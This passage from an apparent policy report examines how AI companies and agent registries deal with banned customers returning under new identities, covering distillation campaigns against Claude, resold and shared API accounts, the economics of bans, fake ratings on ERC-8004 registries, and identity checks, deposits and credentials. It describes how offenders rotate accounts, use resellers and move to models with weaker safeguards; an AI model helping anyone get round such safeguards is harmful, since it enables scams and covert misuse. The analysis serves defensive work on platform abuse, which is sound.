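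In April the White House accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Its memo referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" (ASIS, *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*). The government may have relied partly on what the companies told it, so the memo may not be independent confirmation.

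The problem extends beyond China. In written testimony to Congress that month, Mahmood listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms of copying their models. But in its own February report, Google blamed private companies and researchers all over the world.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September accusations, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). It had also not responded in June to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a widely used technique and attributed the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety". (Anthropic's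 September accusations also covered SenseTime, which it said had trained on Claude conversations bought from data vendors.) A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai likewise described the campaign against distillation as a sign of American unease about China's progress.

These critics have reason to question Anthropic's motives. It competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported limits on chip exports to China, which it says distillation undermines. Its counts come from private records that outsiders can't check. But the fact that distillation is common doesn't explain why the customers needed thousands of accounts under false identities. OpenAI also reported similar evasion on its own platform.

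### Many people behind one account

When access is resold, an account may not correspond to one person. A reseller takes requests from its customers, sends them through accounts it controls and returns the answers. One company can control thousands of accounts, and when many people share an account, they look like one customer to the platform.

Anthropic found such an account while investigating research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. More than a dozen unrelated customers were using it and had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a laboratory associated with a state. The account's history was almost no guide to that person, because they had contributed only a small part of it.

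Suppose a reseller's account sends 1,000 requests a day for twelve people, one of whom is a scammer responsible for 20 of them. The account is 98% clean, so a score based on its history would make the scammer look trustworthy. If the platform bans the account, it also punishes the other eleven people. The reseller then moves all twelve to another account, and the scammer may not notice the ban. A bad score on the old account can't deter the scammer, who never sees it and leaves it behind in the move.

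Some people don't know which company's model they are using. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. One Moonshot customer, who Anthropic thought was probably linked to the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of surveillance footage of a particular person. That request became part of the history of someone else's Anthropic account, and the customer didn't know Anthropic was involved.

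Banning resellers' customers as a group doesn't solve this either, because different companies use the same networks. Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May that some attackers were pooling accounts for several companies' models and sharing the cost, while others used disposable accounts that protected them from bans.

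### A ban as a price

For someone who can always get another account, a ban is a running cost. Suppose an account costs $10. If it lasts five days before the platform closes it, access costs $2 a day. If it lasts one day, access costs $10 a day. Whether faster detection deters the customer depends on how much the misuse earns:

| Daily gain from misuse | Result if accounts last five days | Result if accounts last one day |
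|---|---|---|
| $1 | Loses $1 a day | Loses $9 a day |
| $5 | Gains $3 a day | Loses $5 a day |
| $100 | Gains $98 a day | Gains $90 a day |

The only additional people deterred by faster detection are those who gain between $2 and $10 a day. Anyone gaining less was already deterred, and people gaining more still continue. To deter someone who gains $100 a day, the platform would have to close each account within about two and a half hours.

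Speeding up detection raises the cost of access most when detection is already fast. If a replacement account costs $10, banning accounts after five days instead of ten adds only $1 a day, but banning them after half a day instead of one adds $10 a day. A platform that acts that quickly has less evidence, though, and will probably ban more innocent customers.

A fraudster with a single job, however, such as writing 20 letters in an afternoon, pays $10 whether the account would have lasted one day or five. Faster enforcement helps only if the platform acts before the job is finished, and the grant application took about an hour.

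Sharing accounts further reduces what a ban costs each user. If twelve people share a $10 account that lasts one day, each pays 83 cents. The platform would have to close each account after two hours to make each of them pay $10 a day. Large campaigns can spread the cost over many requests. At $10 each, 3,500 accounts that last one day cost $35,000 a day, but at Alibaba's peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, that is little more than one cent per exchange. If the accounts last five days, it is about a quarter of a cent. These figures exclude what the platform charges for the answers, which an honest customer would also pay.

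Detecting real misuse can take much longer than in the example. In one case in Anthropic's September report, criminals stole a single API key from a victim and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, with their requests charged to the victim's account. Even if they had bought the key for $10, it would have cost them about 48 cents a day.

An eBay seller with years of good ratings has more to lose than a beginner, but someone who replaces banned accounts pays the same $10 each time.

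### Operations that bans disrupted

Bans can still disrupt an operation that depends on a few accounts. Anthropic removed one account that supplied a network of about 70 fake news websites, and traced the network to a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anthropic said it acted before the sites could build a real audience. Most such operations attract little interest anyway, so it is hard to say how much harm the ban prevented.

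An operation with customers of its own can be harder to stop. In May 2026 Anthropic investigated a service that gave dozens of life scientists, including some who worked for military institutions, covert access to Claude. Anthropic banned all the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the requests. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the service with new subscriptions under new identities, while its customers continued to reach Claude by other routes.

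Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a set of accounts instead of banning the accounts one by one. It also gives each organisation it investigates a code number, so it can keep a single record even when the accounts change. This partly restores the fixed names in Friedman and Resnick's model, since the offender cannot discard a code number that Anthropic assigned. But the code number is useful only if investigators recognise the organisation when it returns.

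Refusing dangerous requests seems to have worked better than banning accounts in some cases, because refusals apply to every account. Zhipu tried to copy the computer-security skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. A researcher studying bird flu had to use two of Anthropic's weakest models because the stronger ones blocked such work. Anthropic judged that their help was mostly clerical.

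The offenders could still switch to other models. Zhipu's staff moved to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, expressly because they thought the safeguards were weaker. The service for life scientists began sending sensitive biology questions to a competitor's model. These are successes from one company's point of view, but the misuse may have continued on other models.

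News reports from November give conflicting impressions of the wider effort against copying. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described an aggressive clampdown by the US government and American AI companies. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) reported that China's use of distillation was still broadening. The effects of bans are also hard to separate from those of other measures. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if it lost all access to computing power abroad. A shortage of chips would cause that delay, whether or not Moonshot kept its Claude accounts.

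### What companies tell one another

If banned customers go to competitors, companies can make bans harder to get around by warning each other. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities to help them recognise the same activity. In February, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms also helped Anthropic confirm who was behind some of the copying campaigns.

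Sharing information can also help against parts of an operation that an AI company doesn't control. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, but the studio got much of its access through resellers and could rotate accounts. Anthropic therefore told Apple and Google, whose app stores carried the apps, and the other AI companies whose models the studio used about the operation.

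In the April memo, the US government also committed to sharing intelligence with American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. But these exchanges seem to concern serious campaigns, not the millions of ordinary bans.

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a bill in Congress that would create a public list of organisations responsible for copying American models and allow sanctions against them. Such a list could hurt a company like Alibaba much more than losing another thousand accounts, because Alibaba has customers, investors and a name it can't easily replace.

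However, even companies can easily take on new identities. Anthropic found that MiniMax had set up a shell company, with no obvious link to its parent, to resell access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The shell company offered none of MiniMax's own models, and Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect users' conversations for training. A public list that named only MiniMax would not have warned anyone about the shell company.

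## Evidence from open registries that rate AI agents

ERC-8004 is a public standard that lets anyone register an AI agent and anyone else rate it, with no company in charge. The first draft (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) came out in August 2025, and people have used the system since January 2026. Every entry is public, so outsiders can study all the ratings and learn something about who wrote them. eBay doesn't allow this, and neither does Anthropic, which keeps its record of banned customers private.

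### Three registries

ERC-8004 has separate copies on more than twenty blockchains, including Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, so no single company can change or delete its entries. People write to it from wallets, accounts that their owners control with a secret key. A wallet is free and can be opened without a real name, and one person can open thousands. Each entry costs a small fee.

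The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes the agent and how to reach it. The owner can sell the number. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) points out that the agent's reputation transfers with the number, so the current owner of a clean record may have bought it.

In the reputation registry, a reviewer rates an agent with a number and can add labels such as "uptime" and a file with details of the job. The registry doesn't calculate an official score. Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for searching the registry, says that such websites also have to deal with fake reviewers themselves.

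An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate their own agent, but this rule applies to wallets, not people, so an owner can still leave a rating from a second wallet. An earlier draft on Ethereum's standards website required agents to authorise each reviewer when they accepted a job. That would have prevented strangers from leaving reviews, but according to the draft, operators could still have used fake customers to inflate their ratings. The requirement might also have let dishonest operators choose who reviewed their agents.

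The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. For example, a checker could repeat the task and lose a stake for lying about the result. According to Singh, the developers withdrew this registry for rework, and it is not part of the official system. Without it, customers must rely almost entirely on the ratings.

### Agents that offer nothing

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

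| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

The registries contained 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings in total. Only about 7% of the agents had a valid file that listed a service, and some of those services may not have worked.

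Many of the other entries were blank or copied. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a file. About 49,000 agents, nearly all on BNB Smart Chain, shared the same one-line description of a trading agent. Some blank entries are harmless, since a company may reserve numbers for agents it hasn't launched yet.

Reviewers rated agents even when their registry entries were blank. On Base, 11,800 of the rated agents, or 41%, had no link to a file, so customers couldn't reach them through the registry. Few of the ratings seem to come from agents that had worked together. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, an analysis on an Ethereum research forum, found that agents rarely rate each other.

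### A quarter of a cent per rating

The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. At those prices, all 155,300 ratings would have cost about $620. A single bought review on Amazon cost the seller in the earlier example about $19.

An operator usually needs very few fake ratings. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, on a scale that ends at 100, and the operator wants an average of τ. The number of perfect ratings needed is

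n(τ − m)/(100 − τ), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two perfect ratings to raise its average to 90, which costs about half a cent on Base. Xiong and colleagues calculated that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating to reach 90.

Ruining a competitor's average is even easier, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought it to zero. Reviewers also use incompatible scales. Some score out of 5, some out of 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars.

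A website that compiles the ratings can discard impossible numbers and use the median, which one extreme rating can't move far. But someone who submits about as many fake ratings as there are honest ones can still control the median. Rated agents on Base had about four ratings on average, so submitting enough fake ones would cost roughly a cent.

Cheaters have had little to gain so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received 70 cents in total, which is still 259 times the price of a rating.

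### Following the reviewers' money

Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers who might be working together by tracing the money in their wallets. A new wallet is empty, so someone has to send it money before it can pay blockchain fees. The researchers identified the first wallet that had funded each reviewer's wallet, and followed the chain back if that wallet also had a funder. They flagged reviewers whose money came from the same source, even if the reviewers used different blockchains.

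| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after their removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

This method can flag innocent people, because a cryptocurrency exchange may be the first to fund the wallets of thousands of customers who have never met. The researchers excluded funders that were programs, but an exchange can also pay customers from an ordinary wallet. A company that honestly tests agents and posts the results from several wallets would also look coordinated, and the earlier draft of the standard expected such automated monitors.

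The method can also miss fakes if an operator funds each wallet from a different source or uses a program to fund them all. Xiong and colleagues found 80 wallets on Base that one operator had funded through a program. Each wallet gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of them then did nothing more.

On BNB Smart Chain, twenty wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, and those ratings covered only 312 agents. Nearly three-quarters of these wallets' ratings were exactly 70. The shared funding and repeated score indicate that the wallets did not belong to twenty independent customers.

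The figure for Ethereum is less certain. Flagged reviewers there left about three ratings each, compared with eleven for the others. Disposable wallets would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary customers who had bought their currency from the same exchange.

Proof of payment doesn't settle whether a rating is genuine. Singh recommended giving more weight to ratings that come with a receipt, but only 770 ratings on Base had one. Flagged reviewers wrote 92.6% of these, the same share as among ratings without evidence. Either the method flags many real customers, or people who fake ratings also pay their own agents. Most of the receipts matched real payments, but nearly all that money went into one shared holding account, so the researchers couldn't tell which agents had earned it.

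For agents that also had other ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so flagged ratings did not always inflate scores. The clearest inflation was among the 253 rated agents on Ethereum that listed a service, whose operators also have the most to gain from a good score. Flagged reviewers had rated 81% of these agents, and where other ratings remained, the flagged ones had raised the score by a median of about 16 points.

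### Fake reviewers and fresh starts

This is much more direct evidence of manufactured ratings than of resets. Xiong and colleagues didn't follow operators who abandoned a badly rated agent and registered another, so nobody knows how often that happens.

Both problems arise because new identities cost almost nothing. Fake ratings also make resets cheaper, because on Base an operator can give a new agent twenty perfect ratings for about five cents. Dues can't discourage resets if a newcomer can buy the appearance of experience for so little.

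An operator may be able to escape a bad record without creating a new identity. Ratings stay on the blockchain where the reviewer wrote them, so the same agent can start again on another blockchain. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found practically no correlation between their scores.

A commenter in the standard's discussion thread, *ERC-8004*, proposed requiring every agent to post a stake at registration. Two other proposals instead try to make fake identities useless, one by rating agents according to who pays them and the other by limiting how much money customers can lose.

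### Ratings drawn from payments

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system of the same name that uses payments instead of reviews. The researchers worked at Circle, the company behind USDC, the digital dollar that agents mostly use to pay each other. The system starts with the providers a buyer has already paid, finds other customers of those providers, and looks at whom else those customers pay.

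Suppose Ann has paid a translation agent $4. Two of its other customers have also paid a research agent that Ann has never used. One paid each agent $8, and the other paid each $1. Anduin treats each payment as a pipe as wide as the sum paid, and rates the research agent by how much could flow to it from Ann. In the simplest version, her $4 pipe limits the flow, so the rating is 4. The version that did best in the tests counts Ann's payment once for each of the two customers, which widens her pipe to 8 and raises the rating to 8.

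An attacker can create a thousand wallets and pass money between them at almost no cost, but none of those payments connects to Ann. To connect to her, the fake customers have to pay the translation agent, and they don't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues proved that a fake provider's rating can't exceed the amount its owner has paid to providers the buyer already uses, no matter how many identities the owner creates. The proof assumes that the attacker doesn't control any of those providers and that no honest customer has paid the fake one, so it doesn't cover a provider who serves customers well for a while and then cheats them.

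The researchers tested Anduin on real payments between agents and the services they use, adding simulated attackers who each tried to get a fake provider to the top of buyers' recommendation lists. The table compares the best version of Anduin with a common method that counts how many of a buyer's fellow customers have paid a provider.

| Attacker's aim | Cost with the common method | Cost with Anduin |
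|---|---|---|
| First place for all 813 buyers | $358 | $8,259 |
| First place for the biggest buyer | $1.86 | $291 |
| A place in the top 25 for all 813 buyers | $50 | $554 |

The $8,259 is 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent in 90 days, and about 23 times the cost with the common method. But the biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and deceiving that buyer alone cost $291. An attacker who could sell that buyer more than $291 of worthless service would still profit. The attacker might also recover some of the cost by using or reselling the honest services it had to buy.

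Even with this protection, Anduin was almost as accurate as the common method. It ranked the new provider that a buyer chose next in first place for 22.8% of buyers, compared with 23.2% for the common method. But this measures how well it predicts where buyers will spend money, not whether they get what they paid for. The ledger records the same payment whether the buyer was satisfied or cheated. Repeat purchases would be better evidence of satisfaction, but about half of all buyer-provider pairs had only one payment.

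The 813 buyers were also an unusual group. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 (2.7%) paid anyone in the next 30 days. Some of the others may have returned with a different wallet. If most didn't come back, providers have little future business to lose, and no rating system can deter them much.

Anduin charges honest newcomers no fee, but it can't help them at first. A buyer who has never paid anyone gets no recommendations, and a new provider gets no rating until a customer connects it to other buyers. The provider has to find that customer through advertising or a list of approved providers. It could also buy a rating as an attacker would, by paying popular providers from wallets it controls.

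### A limit on what customers can lose

*AgentValve*, from October 2026, proposes limiting the money at risk. Each participant has links to others, and each link has a monetary limit. A buyer can pay a seller only if a chain of links between them, or several chains together, has enough room for the payment.

Suppose Ann's link to Ben has a limit of $10, and so does Ben's link to a seller, Carl. If Ann pays Carl $5, the system reserves $5 on both links until she reports how the job went:

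- If she is satisfied, the $5 becomes available again on both links, and Ann gets a new direct link to Carl worth $5.
- If she is neutral or doesn't report in time, the $5 becomes available again and nothing else changes.
- If she complains, both links permanently shrink to $5.

If Carl is a cheat with a thousand fake identities, they all depend on the same $10 link from Ben. At any moment, the total honest customers have at risk can't exceed the combined limits on the links from honest participants to the cheat's group. In the tests, this total stayed the same with 10,000 fake identities, but it grew 10,000-fold under policies that trusted each identity's score. That result follows from the design, so the tests mainly show that the software works as intended.

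The limit applies at any one moment, not to the total a seller can steal over time. If a victim doesn't notice the fraud before the deadline, the system treats the job as neutral and the seller can steal the same amount again. Satisfied customers also raise the limit, so a seller can build trust with honest work and then exploit it, as in Gatta and colleagues' model.

Dishonest buyers can also shrink other people's links by making false complaints. If chains can have up to six links, each dollar these buyers pay to honest sellers can destroy up to $5 of trust between honest participants.

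A new seller pays a non-refundable fee for its first link, which comes from a small group of participants that everyone assumes are honest. The fee equals the link's limit, so a seller who wants customers to risk up to $50 has to pay $50. A cheat who steals $50 once breaks even, and gains nothing by splitting the fee among many identities. An honest seller can use the same $50 link repeatedly, but has to pay before earning anything, as with Friedman and Resnick's entry fee. New buyers can make a first purchase without a link, but only from a seller with a direct link from the trusted group.

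Established users also pay. On Ethereum, processing a common payment would cost between 4 and 21 cents, while the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. Other blockchains may be cheaper.

Many honest payments would also fail. In a test of 100 purchases on a network of 1,055 participants, built from real Ethereum payments, the links couldn't carry the payment by any route in 44 cases, and only 50 purchases went through even with generous settings. Nearly all payments succeeded in larger simulated networks with more links, so the system would work best in a market that already had plenty of trust.

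### Victims who never paid

Neither repair could detect harm to third parties, and both would help a reliable supplier of scams grow. If an agent writes convincing scam messages for customers who pay and come back, Anduin recommends it to similar buyers. AgentValve accepts feedback only from the buyer and the seller, and the buyer's satisfaction raises the amount that the agent can handle.

ERC-8004's open rule is better for victims in one respect, because it lets them rate an agent they have never hired. If a pensioner somehow found out which agent wrote the message that fooled her, she could open a wallet and leave a complaint. But readers couldn't tell her complaint from a competitor's lie, and the agent's operator could outweigh it by spending a few cents on positive ratings.

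Xiong and colleagues recommended that each rating refer to a verifiable payment or job. That would make fake reviews harder to produce, but it would also exclude complaints from people like the pensioner, who has no receipt because she was never the agent's customer. A registry could accept these complaints separately, but someone would have to investigate them, and ERC-8004 has nobody in charge who could do that.

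## Trials of identity checks, deposits and limited access for new accounts

ERC-8004 has no operator who could vet newcomers, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can set conditions for opening an account. They can ask for a phone number or passport, require a deposit, or limit new customers' access to their most capable models. Each of these measures makes an account harder to replace, but also burdens honest customers. The evidence on how well they work is mostly prices, company rules and users' complaints, which is weaker than evidence from an experiment like Wibral's.

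### The price of a phone check

Many platforms text a code to the phone of anyone who opens an account, to confirm that there is a person behind it. Some businesses sell these confirmations to people who want fake accounts. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks their prices on more than 500 platforms, and the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives these averages for the year to July 2025:

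| Country of the phone number | Average price of one confirmation |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The price also depends on the platform. It averaged 8 cents for Meta and 12 cents for Amazon, but just over $1 for WhatsApp. The Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology* includes OpenAI among the index's platforms and puts the typical price across all of them at about 50 cents.

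Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used 24,000 accounts to copy Claude. Phone checks for that many accounts would cost $6,240 at the American price and about $118,000 at the Japanese price. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules on photo ID.

However, strict rules in Japan do little to protect a platform that also accepts numbers from Britain. The researchers found a sign of this in prices, which rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp in the month before national elections. Both apps show which country a number comes from, so anyone trying to influence voters needs local accounts. Prices on Facebook and Instagram were not linked to elections, probably because a foreign account works as well there as a local one. After Russia banned registering accounts on other people's behalf, vendors stopped offering Russian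 numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

A confirmation can cost more than its listed price because some attempts fail. When the researchers tried to confirm American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's service worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If buyers also pay for the failures, a 26-cent confirmation with a 21% success rate costs $1.24 per working account. The index doesn't cover passport checks or payment cards, so a complete replacement account on an API platform probably costs more.

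### One number for many accounts

A phone check also costs less per account if one number can confirm several accounts. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) calculated the saving in *Identity Amortization*. Suppose a number costs K and can confirm m accounts, and each account costs a further c. An honest customer with one account pays K + c, while someone with many accounts pays only K/m + c for each.

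In this example, c is 10 cents:

| Price of a number and accounts allowed on it | Honest customer pays | Cheat pays per account |
|---|---|---|
| $1, five accounts | $1.10 | $0.30 |
| $2, five accounts | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| $1, one account | $1.10 | $1.10 |

Doubling the price of a phone number costs an honest customer an extra dollar but adds only 20 cents to a cheater's cost per account. Limiting each number to one account nearly quadruples the cheater's cost and costs an honest customer nothing, unless a family shares a phone.

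Using published prices, Maleki and colleagues calculated that a platform overestimates a cheat's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3 if it assumes that each account needs its own phone number. They also cite an earlier study of Google accounts, which found that 58% of abusive accounts had been verified with a phone number used for five or more accounts.

Limits of this kind can greatly affect the cost of an attack. Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, runs on volunteers' servers. In 2023 it raised the number of servers allowed per internet address from two to eight. In Maleki and colleagues' model, the change made it 8% to 72% cheaper to take over a quarter of the servers that help users find hidden sites. The saving depends on how expensive an address is compared with a server.

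### Passports and selfies

OpenAI applied a similar limit to identity documents in April 2025, when it began checking organisations that use its API before giving them access to its more advanced models. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. A banned customer could therefore use the same passport to verify about four organisations a year.

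The rule has since become stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify more may lose access. The person has to photograph an original government ID and may also have to take a selfie. Businesses may have to explain what they will use the models for, and OpenAI can check their details against official registers.

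This limit inconveniences some honest people. A freelance programmer who sets up API accounts for two small clients can use her passport for only one of them, so the other client has to find someone else with an acceptable ID.

Anthropic started asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026. The check, described in *Identity verification on Claude*, is similar to OpenAI's and requires a physical photo ID and sometimes a selfie. It applies to certain capabilities and to routine checks for abuse, so many customers never see it. The page mentions no limit on accounts per person, though Anthropic could still refuse a banned customer's passport.

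TechRadar reported that some users were worried about what would happen to their data. An outside company, Persona, stores the documents and selfies. Anthropic says it looks at them only when necessary, for example to review an appeal, and that it does not train its models on them.

Neither company's page gives figures on how many banned customers these checks keep out. In one discouraging case, Anthropic banned the covert service for life scientists in May 2026, and within weeks its operator was using new subscriptions under new identities. But the operator may never have faced a document check.

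A passport also identifies only the person who opened the account, not the customers of a reseller who shares it.

### Laws that make marketplaces identify sellers

American and European laws require online marketplaces to identify their sellers. The American INFORM Consumers Act covers sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods and take at least $5,000 within 12 months. According to the FTC, the US consumer regulator, the marketplace then has ten days to collect a bank account number, a tax number and contact details, and another ten to verify them. It must suspend sellers who ignore its requests. A marketplace that breaks the law faces a penalty of $50,120 per violation.

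These thresholds spare casual sellers a lot of paperwork, but they also let a seller commit a short fraud without being checked. Someone who takes money for 50 new cameras at $100 each collects $5,000 with only a quarter of the sales needed to trigger the check. The law covers only physical goods, so it does not apply to AI models or access to them.

Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check a trader's identity before the trader, however small, first sells to consumers in the EU. The text, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires marketplaces to collect a copy of an identity document, an address, payment details and any company registration number, and to make their best efforts to confirm them. The rule covers only traders on sites where consumers can buy from them, so it probably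 would not apply to a hosting platform where hobbyists give away models.

Both laws restrict what a marketplace can do with the information. Under the American law, it can't use data collected solely for identity checks for other purposes unless another law requires it. Under Article 30, it has to delete the data six months after the trader's contract ends. These limits protect traders' privacy, but an expelled trader who waits seven months may look like a newcomer unless the marketplace has other records.

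Temu, a Chinese-owned shopping site, shows that identifying sellers is not enough. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, from November 2026, lists "an ineffective sanction system" among the site's failings. Rijo (2026), in *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%*, explained that Temu's penalties applied to single stores, so a trader with several could carry on in the others without opening a new account. Temu has to collect traders' identity documents under Article 30 of the Act, so it could presumably have matched the stores to their owners.

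The finding is preliminary, and Temu may still persuade the Commission otherwise. In September 2025, Temu had already agreed to pay a $2 million civil penalty in the United States, according to the US Department of Justice's *Temu Agrees to $2M Civil Penalty and Injunction* (2025). The government alleged that Temu had not disclosed enough information about its larger sellers, such as their addresses, and had not consistently given shoppers the required ways to report those sellers.

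The German broadcaster DW reported the Commission's view that AliExpress, which Alibaba owns, had in some cases failed to penalise traders of illegal products at all and had too few staff to review listings. AliExpress replied that the Commission had ignored its "sound risk management framework" and recent improvements in making the decision.

### Limits on new customers

An API platform can also give new customers less access. Usage tiers, which raise a customer's limits with time and spending, are a modern form of Friedman and Resnick's dues. In 2025, OpenAI's highest standard tier required $1,000 in past payments and at least 30 days since the first one. A banned customer who returned had to start again at the lowest tier. The customer didn't lose the money, since it bought model usage, but did have to spend another month with low limits.

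Tiers are easy to get round if one person can open many accounts. Suppose a new account can send 200 requests a day and an established one 10,000. A spammer who needs 10,000 a day can wait a month, or open 50 new accounts at once. If each account needs only a 50-cent phone check, all 50 cost $25. Opening them is much harder if each needs a different person's passport. Tiers and identity checks are therefore more effective together than separately.

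Platforms can also reserve their models' most sensitive abilities for customers they have vetted. OpenAI warns that passing its identity check may not be enough, because some models and programmes require a separate review. For example, a model might give full help with finding security holes to a company that tests banks' computer systems, but refuse an unknown customer.

Honest customers lose less from a restriction like this than from a ban, because those who fail OpenAI's check can keep using whatever they already had access to. But reviewing customers individually takes time, and an established company can supply references more easily than a student. Vetting also does nothing to prevent misuse that needs no special ability, such as writing a few convincing scam letters.

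### Deposits

Chinese marketplaces have used deposits for years. Tmall, Alibaba's site for brands, has typically required each shop to deposit between 50,000 and 150,000 yuan (roughly $7,000 to $21,000), and can take money from the deposit if the shop breaks the rules. Shops also need a registered company and the right to use a trademark, so it is hard to say how much of their good behaviour is due to the deposit.

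A deposit that size would exclude nearly every hobbyist who uploads a model. Some API platforms make customers buy credit in advance, but they can spend it, so there may be little left to confiscate by the time the platform discovers the misuse.

Unlike a phone number, a deposit can't cover several accounts at once. If the deposit is $100, a spammer with 50 accounts has to put up $5,000 and could lose it all. An honest customer gets the $100 back unless the platform bans them by mistake. A platform that keeps forfeited deposits would profit from these mistakes, so it would be better to give the money to victims or a charity.

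A deposit also deters an offender only if the money at risk is their own. Maleki and colleagues cite a similar problem with a plan to stop spam by requiring the sender's computer to do a calculation for each email. Laurie and Clayton concluded that the plan would fail because spammers used other people's hacked computers, and any calculation long enough to deter them would have burdened ordinary senders as well. If a criminal used a stolen API key, the platform would confiscate the victim's deposit.

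### One credential per person

The personhood credential, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in *Personhood credentials* (2024), is a newer version of Friedman and Resnick's idea of a single lifelong name. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that someone is a real person and has not already received a credential from it. The person keeps the credential on their phone and can prove to any website that they have one without giving their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym for that person, which stays the same whenever they use that site.

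If an API platform bans a customer who signed up this way and she tries to open another account, her credential produces the same pseudonym and the platform recognises it. A competitor would see a different pseudonym and could not tell that she had been banned elsewhere. Even if the issuer and the websites compared their records, they could not link her accounts. The credential makes it harder to start over on any one platform, but it is designed to prevent a shared record across platforms.

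The best-known attempt to give everyone one credential is World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It photographs people's irises and issues one World ID to each person. It began in 2023, before Adler and colleagues' paper, and expanded to the United States in 2025. Regulators have objected to its collection of biometric data. Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data in March 2024, and in 2025 a Kenyan court ordered it to delete the data it had collected there.

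*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar limit for AI agents. Each person would get at most one basic credential, and every agent would be tied to a credential, so others could see when several agents belonged to the same person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. If those agents rated one another, a reader who counted agents would greatly overestimate the number of independent opinions.

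Reid and colleagues acknowledge that proof of personhood is not easy to scale. A company can issue credentials to agents on its own platform, but nobody can force people who run agents on their own computers to take part. People can also lend or sell their credentials, in which case the credential would identify a real person who had no part in the misuse or who denied having one.

### Shared ban lists

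If companies shared a list of banned customers, an offender could not easily move to a competitor. Mastercard keeps a list, called MATCH, of businesses whose banks have stopped handling their card payments for reasons such as fraud. Other banks check it before they accept a business, and entries normally stay for five years. Losing the ability to take cards can ruin a shop, so the threat of being listed is serious, but a mistaken entry can also do serious harm, especially since the shop generally has to persuade the bank that listed it to remove the entry.

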